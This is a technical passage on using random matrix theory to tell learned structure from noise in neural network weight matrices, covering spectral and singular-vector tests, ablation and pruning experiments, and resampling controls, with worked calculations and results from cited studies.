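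By the same calculation, matrix shape alone could explain one of Dewage and colleagues' main findings. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so its key and value matrices have fewer rows than its query matrices. The query matrices average 1,535 outliers and the value matrices only 219, and Dewage and colleagues take this as a sign that shared value heads store information differently. But a random matrix with the shape of the value matrices, 1,024 × 4,096, would have only about 140 outliers under the median rule. The difference in shape would therefore produce a ninefold drop between random matrices, more than the sevenfold drop they observed. Shape can't explain why the key matrices, which have the same shape as the value matrices, average 341 outliers.

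A threshold by Gavish and Donoho, which Nishikawa and colleagues cite, removes a component when keeping it would make the matrix a worse approximation of its learned part. With σ√n = 1, the bulk of a square matrix ends at 2 and the threshold is 4/√3, or 2.31. For the 768 × 3,072 matrix, the bulk ends at 1.5 and the threshold is about 1.76. A singular value of 2.1 in the square matrix is evidence that the matrix contains something learned, but noise has distorted that component so much that dropping it gives a smaller error. If σ is unknown, the threshold can be calculated from the median singular value. In a random square matrix the median is 0.808σ√n, so the threshold is 2.31/0.808 = 2.86 times the median.

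### Testing the singular vectors

The singular vectors provide a second test. In a large random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√m, which physicists call the Porter–Thomas distribution. Thamm and colleagues compare each vector's entries with this distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. A low p-value means random entries would rarely fit so badly. Because individual p-values vary widely, Thamm and colleagues average them over windows of 15 neighbouring singular values.

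Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, refined the test by simulating random vectors to correct for the fact that a singular vector has length one, so its entries are not quite independent. The averaged p-values of random vectors fluctuate around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In the first hidden layer of an image classifier, the average fell more than two standard deviations below 0.5 for singular values above 2.3, the top 14.3% of the spectrum. A Marchenko–Pastur fit to the same layer put the upper edge at about 2, so the two tests roughly agree for this layer.

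The vector test can also miss learned directions, because it uses only the histogram of a vector's entries. Shuffling the entries changes the vector's direction almost completely but leaves the p-value unchanged. The test can detect a vector with a few very large entries, such as one that reads from a handful of neurons, but it can't distinguish a random vector from a learned one that spreads over many neurons and has a bell-shaped histogram.

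Thamm and colleagues also tested the gaps between neighbouring singular values. After they rescaled the spectrum so that the average gap is 1, the gaps s in a random matrix should follow

P(s) = (πs/2) exp(−πs²/4).

This formula holds for a very wide class of random matrices, so it can be used without estimating σ. But every trained layer tested also fit it, including the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, two large image classifiers that work well. Because trained and untrained layers both fit the formula, it is of little use for finding what training added.

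### What the tests found in trained networks

Thamm and colleagues found that only the singular vectors with the largest singular values failed the Porter–Thomas test in their trained image classifiers. They matched the rest of the spectrum with a modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, setting its lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitting its upper edge and variance separately. This makes a good fit easier to get than with the strict law.

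The random-matrix test may suit large modern networks less well. Dewage and colleagues and Nishikawa and colleagues both cite Martin and Mahoney, who found heavy-tailed spectra in large networks, with singular values that trail off gradually instead of stopping at an edge. Thamm and colleagues dispute that these tails follow a power law. They plotted their estimate of the tail's exponent along the spectrum, where a power law would produce a flat stretch, and found no such stretch in most of their networks. But a tail can lack a clean edge even if it doesn't follow a power law, and where to set the threshold is then partly a matter of choice.

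Staats, Thamm and Rosenow's noise filter paper gives the clearest documented case of the vector test missing something a network had learned. They trained image classifiers with some or all of the labels randomly shuffled, so the networks had to memorize wrong answers. The networks stored the memorized labels mainly in components with intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random. A network trained on correct labels kept its high accuracy on the training images until they had removed about 90% of the singular values in one convolutional layer. With fully shuffled labels, accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed more than 30% of that layer's singular values.

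Whether these components matter depends on the inputs, because memorizing wrong labels raises accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. In a network trained with 40% of its labels shuffled, removing about 90% of the singular values raised accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 percentage points. The filter also shrinks the large singular values, which the noise had inflated, and the two steps together raised accuracy by up to 6%. Filtering no longer helped when the network was trained for much longer than it needed to memorize its training set. The researchers think information and noise had mixed throughout the spectrum by then.

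Nishikawa and colleagues found that the bulk can hold useful information even without deliberate label noise. When they removed the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range from a fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%.

Dewage and colleagues checked their labels by removing components from language models. When they set all 112,458 outliers in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B to zero, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, about chance. Removing 139,423 randomly chosen bulk values from LLaMA-1-7B lowered its accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.4%. The two tests used different models and removed only roughly the same number of components. The components also differed in size. The outliers hold about 75% to 88% of the sum of squares in Mistral's query, key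 and output matrices and 44% in its value matrices, so removing them deletes far more of each matrix than removing the same number of bulk values would.

Their result for value matrices, however, suggests that the bulk matters. In LLaMA-3-8B, they zeroed 7,013 bulk components, about a fifth of the value matrices' components. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, again about chance. If their threshold was too low, as the calculation above suggests, these components lay well inside the true bulk, and the result is stronger evidence against treating the bulk as disposable. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the value matrices store learned information across many singular values, but they tested only one random subset.

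### Pruning at the Marchenko–Pastur edge

One way to test whether the bulk can be discarded is to remove it and measure the network's accuracy. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) removed singular values below the edge while training small image classifiers. They assumed that these values probably come from the random part of the weights, which they took to contain no valuable information. Accuracy stayed the same or improved after pruning.

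The assumption held up less well in larger models. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, studied a vision transformer, which classifies images with the same architecture that language models use. On average, 88.55% of the singular values in its layers lay below the edge. Removing small singular values significantly degraded the network, so they dropped that step. Their final method instead sets small entries of the singular vectors to zero in every second pruning cycle, with a cutoff that depends on how far the singular value lies below the edge. It also removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes in every cycle, and in the early cycles it removes more from layers whose spectra look more random. The Marchenko–Pastur curve fit some layers with an error of 1% and others with an error of over 50%.

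*Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* (Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues, 2026) compared several pruning methods on the same kind of model, with a short round of further training after each cut. With half the weights gone, accuracy fell from 85.11% to 81.67% after removing the smallest weights, 82.57% after pruning directly by the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and 83.37% with a hybrid method that at this level cuts too much and then restores the most useful weights. The spectrum therefore adds some information about what to cut. However, the paper says it does not claim that every direction below the edge is noise, and the further training may have repaired damage from the cuts.

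The 2026 paper also proves when removing part of a layer is safe, and the proof does not depend on the spectrum. Suppose R is the part to remove and x is the activation that reaches it on some input. Let L be a bound on how much the later layers can amplify a change in this layer's output, comparing the largest change in any logit with the largest change in any output entry. Removing R then changes each logit by at most

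L · max|Rx|,

where the maximum is over the entries of Rx. The predicted class can't change if its logit leads the next one by more than twice this amount. A structured R passes if the activations barely reach it, and a random R fails if the later layers respond strongly to it. Checking the condition requires the data and the rest of the network, so it is a functional test.

A random R is only one way to meet the condition. If R has independent normal entries with variance g/n, where n is the number of outputs, each entry of Rx has a standard deviation of √(g/n) times the length of x, which is small in a wide layer. But L can grow as the layer widens. The readout from a random channel in the previous section adds up d small outputs, weighted by one column of the random matrix. With d = 1,000, each output is about 0.03 times the length of the input, but the readout can multiply the largest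 output by about 25. The bound is then too large for the theorem to show that a random channel can be removed.

The random version of the theorem also assumes that R is independent of the activations and the later layers. This assumption fails for a random channel because the later layers are fitted to the particular draw. The 2025 paper relies on a similar condition, that the combined effect of the surrounding layers shrinks relative to the width of the network. Neither condition follows from a good Marchenko–Pastur fit. Berlyand and colleagues also say they have no estimate of L for modern transformer blocks, so in practice their pruning methods use the theorem as a guide without verifying its condition.

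### Comparing singular vectors with activations

Staats and colleagues looked for another sign of learning in language models. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations that enter it, whose eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another. They then gave each input singular vector vₖ the score

Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ),

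its largest overlap with any of these directions. For random vectors with 768 entries, this maximum is about 0.12.

In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the singular vectors of outliers at both ends of the spectrum scored above 0.5, and scores dropped considerably inside the bulk. Llama's query matrix had high scores for a few outliers at the top of the spectrum. In Pythia, the attention-output matrix from the same depth had no outliers and no notable overlap with the activations, but the same type of matrix five blocks later did overlap with them at its largest singular values.

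Staats and colleagues also followed Pythia through training. At the start, the singular vectors of its weight matrices did not align with the activations. After 1,000 updates, the vectors with the largest singular values had begun to align in every type of matrix. The attention-output matrix later lost this alignment, and the vectors with the smallest singular values became aligned only late in training.

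The overlap supports the view that outliers come from learning, but it doesn't show that later layers now respond to those components. Each gradient has the form δxᵀ, so gradient descent aligns the two sets of directions whether or not the network goes on to use the result. A high overlap may therefore reflect only past updates.

The score also ignores how much the activations vary along fⱼ, so a singular vector that matches a direction with almost no variance can score close to 1 but produce almost no output. A component with a low score can also still receive signal. If vₖ is an equal mixture of 100 of the directions fⱼ, its largest overlap is only 0.1, even though it may lie entirely within the reached subspace. The input vectors of a random channel are mixtures of this kind, so they score no better than chance even though the channel passes on every feature.

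### When the verdict is wrong

A matrix can fail the spectral test even when its weights contain nothing learned. Suppose training leaves a 768 × 3,072 random matrix unchanged on the 1,536 input directions that the data span, while weight decay shrinks it to zero on the other 1,536. If σ√n = 1 at the start, the nonzero singular values end up between 0.21 and 1.21. Estimating σ from all the entries puts the edges of the bulk at 0.35 and 1.06, so about a fifth of the singular values fall outside it, some above and some below. Their input singular vectors also lie in the subspace that the data span, so these outliers would look learned even though they come from the random initialization.

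The test can also miss something the network learned. Suppose a square matrix is the sum of a learned component θuvᵀ and random entries with variance 1/n, so that the bulk ends at 2. For large n, the learned component produces an outlier only if θ is greater than 1. The outlier appears at θ + 1/θ, and the squared overlap between its singular vector and u is 1 − 1/θ².

| Learned strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
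|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

For a rectangular matrix, Nishikawa and colleagues give the detection limit as (m/n)^(1/4) in units of σ√n, which is 0.71 for the 768 × 3,072 example. Above the limit, inverting the formula gives the learned strength θ from an observed singular value ν. For the square matrix, θ = (ν + √(ν² − 4))/2. Gavish and Donoho's threshold of 4/√3 corresponds to θ = √3, where the squared overlap is two thirds.

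A network can still easily use some components below the limit. With n = 1,000 and θ = 0.9, an activation of length one along v produces an output of 0.9 along u from the learned component, while the random part adds only about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03 in that direction. A later neuron that reads along u receives a signal nearly 30 times stronger than the noise. The spectral test misses the component because it has to find u and v among all possible directions, whereas training has already aligned the later neuron's weights with u.

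Many weak components can together make up the whole bulk. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is the sum of 100,000 feature components, each with its own random input and output directions and a strength of 0.1. Every entry is then a sum of 100,000 small, nearly independent terms, so it looks normally distributed, with variance 1/1,000. The spectrum comes very close to the Marchenko–Pastur law, and each component is far below the detection limit. Yet when the input contains only one feature, its signal along its own output direction is about three times as large as the interference from all the others. A matrix made entirely of features can therefore look like noise, though this calculation doesn't show that trained networks contain such matrices. Thamm and colleagues describe a related case, in which a student network copies a random teacher.

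A random channel fits the law because its entries are independent random numbers. Staats and colleagues trained a network whose weights stayed nearly random by multiplying its final outputs by 15 before turning them into probabilities. Very small changes to the weights were then enough to learn the task, so the trained matrices stayed close to their starting values. This network reached 44% accuracy, compared with 53% for one trained normally. Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values significantly lowered this network's accuracy but had almost no effect on the normal network's.

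A better estimate of σ or a better threshold cannot solve this problem. Suppose two matrices are drawn from the same random distribution, and later layers have learned to use the output of the first while nothing uses the output of the second. The two matrices have the same expected spectrum and the same distributions of singular vectors and of spacings between singular values, because the difference between them lies in the later layers.

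## Removing components and measuring the damage

Ablation shows whether the network's output changes when part of a matrix is gone, which the spectrum alone can't reveal. A typical test has six steps:

1. Choose a basis, which determines how to cut the matrix into components.
2. Sort the components by size and split them into groups, for example ten groups of equal size.
3. Set one group to zero, in a single matrix or in every matrix of the same type.
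4. Run the network on held-out inputs and measure how its output changes.
5. Restore the group and repeat with the next one.
6. Remove random groups of the same size as a control.

### Choosing the basis, the groups and the measure

The usual basis is the singular components of W, which require no data. The alternative is to weight the matrix by its activations first. Let C be the second moment of the activations, as before, and write it as C = SSᵀ. Each singular component σuvᵀ of the product WS corresponds to the piece σuvᵀS⁻¹ of W, and the average squared output of that piece is

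σ² vᵀS⁻¹C(S⁻¹)ᵀv = σ².

In this basis, a component's singular value alone determines its output energy, the average squared length of its output. Abbasi and colleagues remove components in this basis but rank them by their estimated effect on the loss. If the activations always have zero projection onto some directions, S has no inverse, and the tester has to handle the part of W that acts on those directions separately.

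A single component usually does too little damage to measure, so testers remove groups. The damage from a group can differ greatly from the sum of its members' damage. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), a compression method, approximates the change in loss as

ΔL = ½ Σₚ Σ_q H̄ₚ_q δσₚ δσ_q,

where δσₚ is the change in singular value p and H̄ₚ_q measures how strongly components p and q interact. Removing components one at a time measures only the terms with p = q. Suppose each of 100 components raises the loss by 0.0001 when removed alone. If they don't interact, removing all of them raises the loss by 0.01. If they all affect the prediction in the same way, their effects add before they are squared, and the loss rises by 100² × 0.0001 = 1. Components that cancel each other produce the opposite error.

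The last choice is how to measure damage. Perplexity and accuracy are easy to interpret, but both can stay the same or improve while the network's answers change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the predicted probabilities before removal, p, with those after it, p′:

KL(p‖p′) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ/p′ₜ).

It is zero only if the two predictions are identical, so it is the better measure of whether a component is disposable.

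### What removal does to a random matrix

Removing large singular components usually does more damage than removing small ones. To judge whether this reflects learning, we need to know what would happen with a random matrix.

Suppose W is a large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its bulk ends at 2, and its inputs are unrelated to its singular vectors. Every component then receives the same squared input on average, so its share of the output energy is proportional to its squared singular value ν². For a square matrix, the Marchenko–Pastur law becomes a quarter circle:

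P(ν) = √(4 − ν²)/π, for ν between 0 and 2.

Substituting ν = 2 sin θ gives the fraction F of components whose singular values lie below ν, and the share E of the output energy that they carry:

F = (2θ + sin 2θ)/π and E = (4θ − sin 4θ)/(2π).

For the bottom half, F = 0.5, which gives θ = 0.416 and E = 0.106, so the bottom half carries about 11% of the output energy. Setting F = 0.9 gives E = 0.686, so the top tenth carries 31%. Setting F = 0.1 gives E = 0.0008, so the bottom tenth carries about 0.1%. The same calculation for a matrix with four times as many columns as rows gives a flatter curve.

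| Components removed | Energy lost, square matrix | Energy lost, 1:4 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 31% | 19% |
| Bottom half | 11% | 29% |
| Bottom fifth | 0.7% | 8% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.1% | 3% |

For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If later layers respond equally to every output direction, the damage from removing a component should therefore be roughly proportional to its share of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). This rule breaks down for large cuts. In a square random matrix, the top tenth of singular values carries nearly 400 times as much energy as the bottom tenth. A random matrix would therefore produce a steeply falling damage curve if the network used all of it, so a steep fall alone is not evidence of learning.

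A rise in damage at the bottom of the spectrum is more informative. In a random matrix of any shape, each group of components has less energy than the group above it. If removing the smallest components does more damage than removing larger ones, their singular values can't be the reason. Either the activations are unusually large along those components' input directions, or later layers respond unusually strongly to their outputs.

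A second control is to remove a random subspace of the same dimension. Xu did this with the unembedding of ten language models. Cutting the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than cutting random directions (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). When Xu instead chose the singular directions to cut by their expected effect on the predicted probabilities, the loss rose by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than with random directions.

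This problem would not have shown up in a comparison of only the two ends of the spectrum, because in nine of the ten models, removing the 5% of directions with the largest singular values did at least as much damage as removing the 5% with the smallest.

### Removing tenths of the spectrum in Pythia and BERT

Staats and colleagues split the singular values of every weight matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into tenths. For one type of matrix, they set one tenth of the singular values to zero in every block of the model and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

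Removing smaller singular values from the query, key and value matrices did less damage. These matrices are square in Pythia, so the damage would also decline in a random matrix. Their outlier singular values, whose singular vectors overlap with the activations, are better evidence that the matrices learned something.

The feed-forward layers behaved differently. Each has an up-projection matrix, which widens the signal, and a down-projection matrix, which narrows it. In both, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. The matrices' shape explains part of this, because the smallest tenth holds about 40 times as large a share of the energy in a 1:4 random matrix as in a square one. But removing the smallest tenth should still do the least damage, so shape can't explain why it did more than removing a middle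 tenth. Learning is the more likely explanation, because these matrices also have outliers below the bulk that overlap with the activations.

The attention-output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, were less sensitive overall. Staats and colleagues relate this to the matrices staying close to their random starting values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen random layers in their appendix were very sensitive. Weight decay may have shrunk the attention-output matrices' contribution. A transformer also adds each block's output to a running total, called the residual stream, so most of the signal can bypass a damaged matrix.

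Staats and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, in their BERT experiment. They removed a tenth of the components from all matrices at once, except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth reduced accuracy only when they did it after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced the model to nearly random guessing. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning. By the random baseline, it would be the least influential.

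Either the small values become important during fine-tuning, or fine-tuning repairs the damage from an earlier cut. Testing the pretrained model immediately after the cut on predicting hidden words, the task BERT was originally trained on, could distinguish the two. If its predictions were worse than before the cut, the small values already mattered before fine-tuning.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) measured how the singular values of language models changed after two kinds of fine-tuning. The values moved by no more than about 0.005, and the changes were not concentrated at either end of the spectrum. Resetting the values to what they were before barely affected performance. This is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't work by resizing small singular values. It could still work by changing the singular vectors, because the reset leaves the fine-tuned vectors in place.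 Ablation, by contrast, removes a component's vectors along with its value.

Staats and colleagues also suggest that pruning small singular values could undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend. They tested only question answering, so this remains a conjecture. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) advises similar caution about using weight statistics as evidence that alignment is shallow or deep.

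### Networks built on random layers

The most direct evidence about random weights comes from two experiments in the appendix to a paper by Staats and colleagues. Both used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes.

The first experiment compared an ordinary network with the "lazy" network from the previous section, whose weights stayed nearly random because its logits were multiplied by 15. Each network had 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs. The lazy network's loss was also divided by 15² so that it could be trained with a normal learning rate.

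Removing the smallest 20% of the singular values from all three hidden layers significantly reduced accuracy only in the lazy network. As more were removed, the lazy network continued to lose a larger share of its accuracy than the other network, until both approached random guessing with about 90% removed.

Much of this damage could come from the first layer. Its matrix is 512 × 3,072, and in a random matrix of that shape the bottom fifth carries about 10% of the output energy. The other two matrices are square, and the bottom fifth of a random square matrix carries only 0.7%. Cutting one layer at a time would show whether the later layers depend on the tiny signals in the square matrices.

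The factor of 15 also complicates the comparison. Before the multiplication, the lazy network's logits can differ by 15 times less than usual and still fit the training labels. A disturbance that an ordinary network would tolerate may therefore change the lazy network's answer, even if the disturbed components carry no particular feature.

The second experiment avoids the rescaling. It is the earlier comparison between a fully trained network and one with two frozen random layers, both with hidden layers of 512, 512, 256 and 256 neurons. Removing 80% of the singular-value mass (the plain sum of the singular values) from the first two layers reduced the partly frozen network to random guessing but did little harm to the fully trained one.

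Cuts that remove the same share of mass can remove different numbers of components. If the smallest singular values go first, keeping 20% of the mass leaves about 49 of the 512 components in a random 512 × 512 matrix and about 77 of 512 in a random 512 × 3,072 matrix. The two matrices retain about 30% and 25% of their output energy, respectively. A trained matrix with a few very large singular values would keep even fewer components, but those could hold much more of its energy. For example, if 502 singular values follow the quarter circle and ten others equal 12, the same cut leaves about nine components, which hold two thirds of the sum of squares.

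We would still expect a random channel to collapse as the frozen network did, because each feature is spread across all the components and a large cut weakens every feature. Reducing 512 output directions to 49 raises the ratio of interference to signal by a factor of about √(512/49) ≈ 3.2. In a trained layer, by contrast, the useful features can lie mostly in the few components that remain.

Part of the collapse may also come from shrinking activations. After two layers that keep 25% and 30% of their output energy, the activations could be only about a quarter of their usual length. The biases of the later layers don't shrink, so they would have far more influence on the result than during training. Multiplying each truncated layer by a constant that restores the usual length would show how much of the collapse this explains.

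Ablation can show that a network depends on a random layer, but not whether the later layers depend on that layer's exact weights. Testing that requires replacing the weights with a fresh random draw. The experiments also used small classifiers without a residual stream, so all information had to pass through every layer. A random matrix in a language model may matter much less.

### When removal improves the network

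Two earlier studies of language models seem to contradict each other about small singular values. *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (Hsu, Hua and colleagues, 2022) found that removing the smallest ones hurt performance, whereas *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that removing them could help.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They then divided each layer's singular values into tenths and removed the same tenth from all layers at once. The table shows how much each removal lowered the score and each group's approximate share of the squared singular values, calculated from the group means.

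| Tenth removed | Mean singular value | Share of squared values | Drop, plain SVD | Drop, Fisher-weighted SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest) | 2.674 | 37% | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1.933 | 19% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1.622 | 14% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1.381 | 10% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.176 | 7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.994 | 5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 0.828 | 4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.671 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
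| 9 | 0.519 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 (smallest) | 0.353 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |

From the first group to the ninth, the damage falls along with the singular values, as it would in a random matrix. But removing the tenth group does about 100 times as much damage as removing the ninth, relative to each group's share of the squared singular values.

The last column comes from Fisher-weighted SVD, which Hsu and colleagues proposed. This method estimates each weight's importance by its average squared gradient, which approximates the Fisher information. It then adds up these values over all the weights that read from the same input neuron, multiplies those weights by the square root of the total, and takes the SVD of the result. After removing the smallest components, it divides by the same square roots to undo the weighting.

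This changes which directions fall into the last group. Since the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, the weighting favours input neurons with large activations, especially on inputs where the loss responds strongly to the layer's output. A component that reads from these neurons ranks higher, even if its original singular value is small. The weighted method often reproduces the matrix less accurately, but it preserves task performance better. *Compressing What Matters* (2026), a later paper, describes this as replacing a generic mathematical objective with a task-specific one.

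Sharma and colleagues' method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), keeps only the largest singular components of a chosen weight matrix. They tried many combinations of matrix, layer and amount removed, picked the best on a validation set and tested it on separate questions. The accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rose from 13.1% to 24.0% on a set of factual questions called CounterFact. The gains came mostly from reducing feed-forward matrices in later layers, while reducing those in early layers hurt performance.

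The questions that the model answered correctly only after the cut were mostly about facts that were rare in its training data. Before the cut, it had often answered them with common words such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components instead, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind. They describe these components as noisy, but a component that answers a question about a name with the wrong name has learned something, so it isn't random noise. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) suggests that the full model follows common word patterns, such as what usually comes after "in", and that the reduced model uses the context better.

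Removing the components improved accuracy on this task, but they are still load-bearing by the definition used here, because almost doubling the accuracy means changing many answers. Perplexity on the model's training text also rose, from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. In another test, which asks for a person's gender from a short biography, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% while the loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20.

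Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed to find helpful cuts. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) use gradients from 100 examples to choose which matrices to cut. They also split each matrix into blocks of rows and cut each block separately. They report accuracy gains of up to 24.6 percentage points. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) aims to choose the matrices without gradients.

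Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning, which Hsu and colleagues did before cutting their model and Sharma and colleagues did not do at all. Fine-tuning may well contribute, but it can't be the only reason small singular values matter, because they also mattered in the feed-forward layers of Pythia, which had only been pretrained. The studies also measured different things. LASER raised accuracy on selected tasks but slightly worsened perplexity, the measure used in the Pythia experiment. LASER also cuts only matrices where cutting helps, whereas the BERT experiment cut every layer.

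### How ablation can mislead

Removing a component may do damage by changing the size of the activations. Transformers repeatedly normalize their activations, dividing them by a measure of their overall size. For example, the activation vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If a cut removes the second entry, the length falls to 3 and the first entry becomes 1 after normalization instead of 0.6, even though the cut did not touch it. A component can therefore matter because it controls the scale of the other activations.

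One can separate the two effects by holding the normalization factor at its original value while removing the component. Xu did this at the end of the network, then repeated the test with the factor recalculated. Across 56 combinations of model, text and position, recalculating the factor left the effect on the predictions unchanged or increased it by up to 21%, so scale explains little there. Scale can explain most of the effect elsewhere. Xu cites work on entropy neurons, which adjust how confident a model's predictions are. In that work, about 80% of the neurons' effect passed through the normalization factor in GPT-2 and about 40% in Pythia.

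Later layers can also hide the damage by compensating for the missing component. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, and a later layer adds 1.5 whenever that contribution is absent. Removing the component then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Holding the later layers' outputs at their original values during the test would give the full drop of 2, which is the component's direct effect. Someone compressing the model needs the smaller number, because the later layers will still be there, while someone explaining the model needs both. The problem doesn't arise at the unembedding, because no layer comes after it.

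Further training can compensate for far more of the damage. When Hsu and colleagues kept only a third of the singular components in BERT's transformer layers, its average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9. Three more rounds of training brought it back to 80.1. Measuring damage after retraining therefore shows whether the network can learn to do without a component, not whether the original network used it.

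The test inputs may also miss the cases where a component matters. If a network uses a component on one input in 10,000, a random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such case. The tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, if removing the component raises the loss by 5 nats on each such input, the average over all inputs rises by only 0.0005 nats. A better approach is to search a large collection for the inputs with the largest |vᵀx|, where the component's output is largest, and measure the damage on those separately.

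The singular components may also be the wrong pieces to remove. In the earlier example of a frozen 1,000 × 1,000 random layer whose data reach only 200 input directions, every singular component mixes used and unused directions. Removing the smallest 230 components removes about 1% of both the output energy and the sum of squared weights, so nearly all of the matrix appears to be needed.

The picture changes if one first splits the matrix by its inputs:

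W = WP + W(I − P),

where P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the reached subspace and I is the identity matrix. The second term holds about 80% of the sum of squared weights, and removing it has no effect on the output for these data.

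## Replacing components with fresh random draws

In the frozen layer just described, removing the part that acts on the 200 directions the data reach would break the network, but another random matrix from the same distribution might have worked just as well. Resampling tests this by replacing a component A with a random draw B that shares chosen statistics with A.

If the output stays within the tolerance, the network needs at most the statistics that A and B share. Otherwise, it needs something in A that those statistics don't capture. A single draw may be unrepresentative, so the tester should repeat the test with several draws and report the spread of the results.

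### Choosing what to keep

Let W have m rows, one for each neuron, and n columns. The options below run roughly from the weakest constraint to the strongest.

- Entry variance: compute the variance of W's entries and draw mn independent normal numbers with mean 0 and that variance. This keeps the overall size of the matrix and nothing else.
- Singular values: write W = UΣVᵀ, keep Σ, and replace U and V with random orthogonal matrices U′ and V′. To make each one, fill a square matrix with independent normal numbers and use a QR decomposition, which splits it into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a triangular matrix. Then flip the signs of the columns so that the triangular matrix has a positive diagonal. No test of the singular values can distinguish U′ΣV′ᵀ from W.
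- Weight covariance: treat each row of W as one sample and compute K = WᵀW/m. Then draw an m × n matrix G of independent normal numbers with variance 1 and use GK^(1/2). The new neurons favour the same input directions as the old ones, but each neuron gets a new random mixture of them.
- Sign pattern: keep the sign of every entry, and shuffle the magnitudes separately among the positive entries and among the negative ones.

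The covariance method preserves K only on average. If W is square and all its singular values are 1, then GK^(1/2) is an ordinary random matrix with singular values from about 0 to 2. Multiplying W from the left by a random orthogonal matrix Q preserves WᵀW exactly. QW has the same singular values and input directions as W, and only the output directions change.

The sign pattern is a different kind of constraint, because it retains information about each individual entry. Suppose the entries are normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The new entry is sign(w)|g|, where |g| is an unrelated magnitude from the same distribution. Its correlation with w is

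ρ = E|w| E|g| / σ² = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

The first three methods produce matrices whose correlation with W is zero on average. A matrix that keeps the signs of W stays correlated with it, so it is a noisy copy of W rather than a fresh draw.

### Why a fresh draw does more damage than none

Suppose R is a random matrix with m rows and independent entries of mean 0 and variance σ², and R′ is an independent draw from the same distribution. Setting R to zero changes the layer's output by Rx, with an expected squared length of

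E‖Rx‖² = mσ²‖x‖².

Replacing R with R′ changes the output by R′x − Rx. Its expected squared length is

E‖R′x − Rx‖² = E‖R′x‖² + E‖Rx‖² − 2E[(R′x)·(Rx)] = 2mσ²‖x‖².

The last expectation is zero because R′ has mean zero and is independent of R. A fresh draw therefore produces twice the expected squared error of ablation.

For example, suppose the original output is (3, 4), with squared length 25. Removing it gives a squared error of 25. In a wide layer, an unrelated output of the same length is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the perpendicular vector (−4, 3) can represent a resampled output. Replacing (3, 4) with (−4, 3) changes the output by (−7, −1), which gives a squared error of 50. Both methods remove the signal that later layers use, but resampling also adds noise of the same squared length.

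For small changes, the KL divergence should also double if the later layers respond equally to the two kinds of error. So if resampling does twice as much damage as ablation, that is only what this calculation predicts.

Replacing any matrix W with QW, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix, gives an expected squared error of exactly 2‖Wx‖² on every input x, because Q preserves the length of Wx and has mean zero. This holds even if W is fully learned, so the factor of two doesn't show that W is random.

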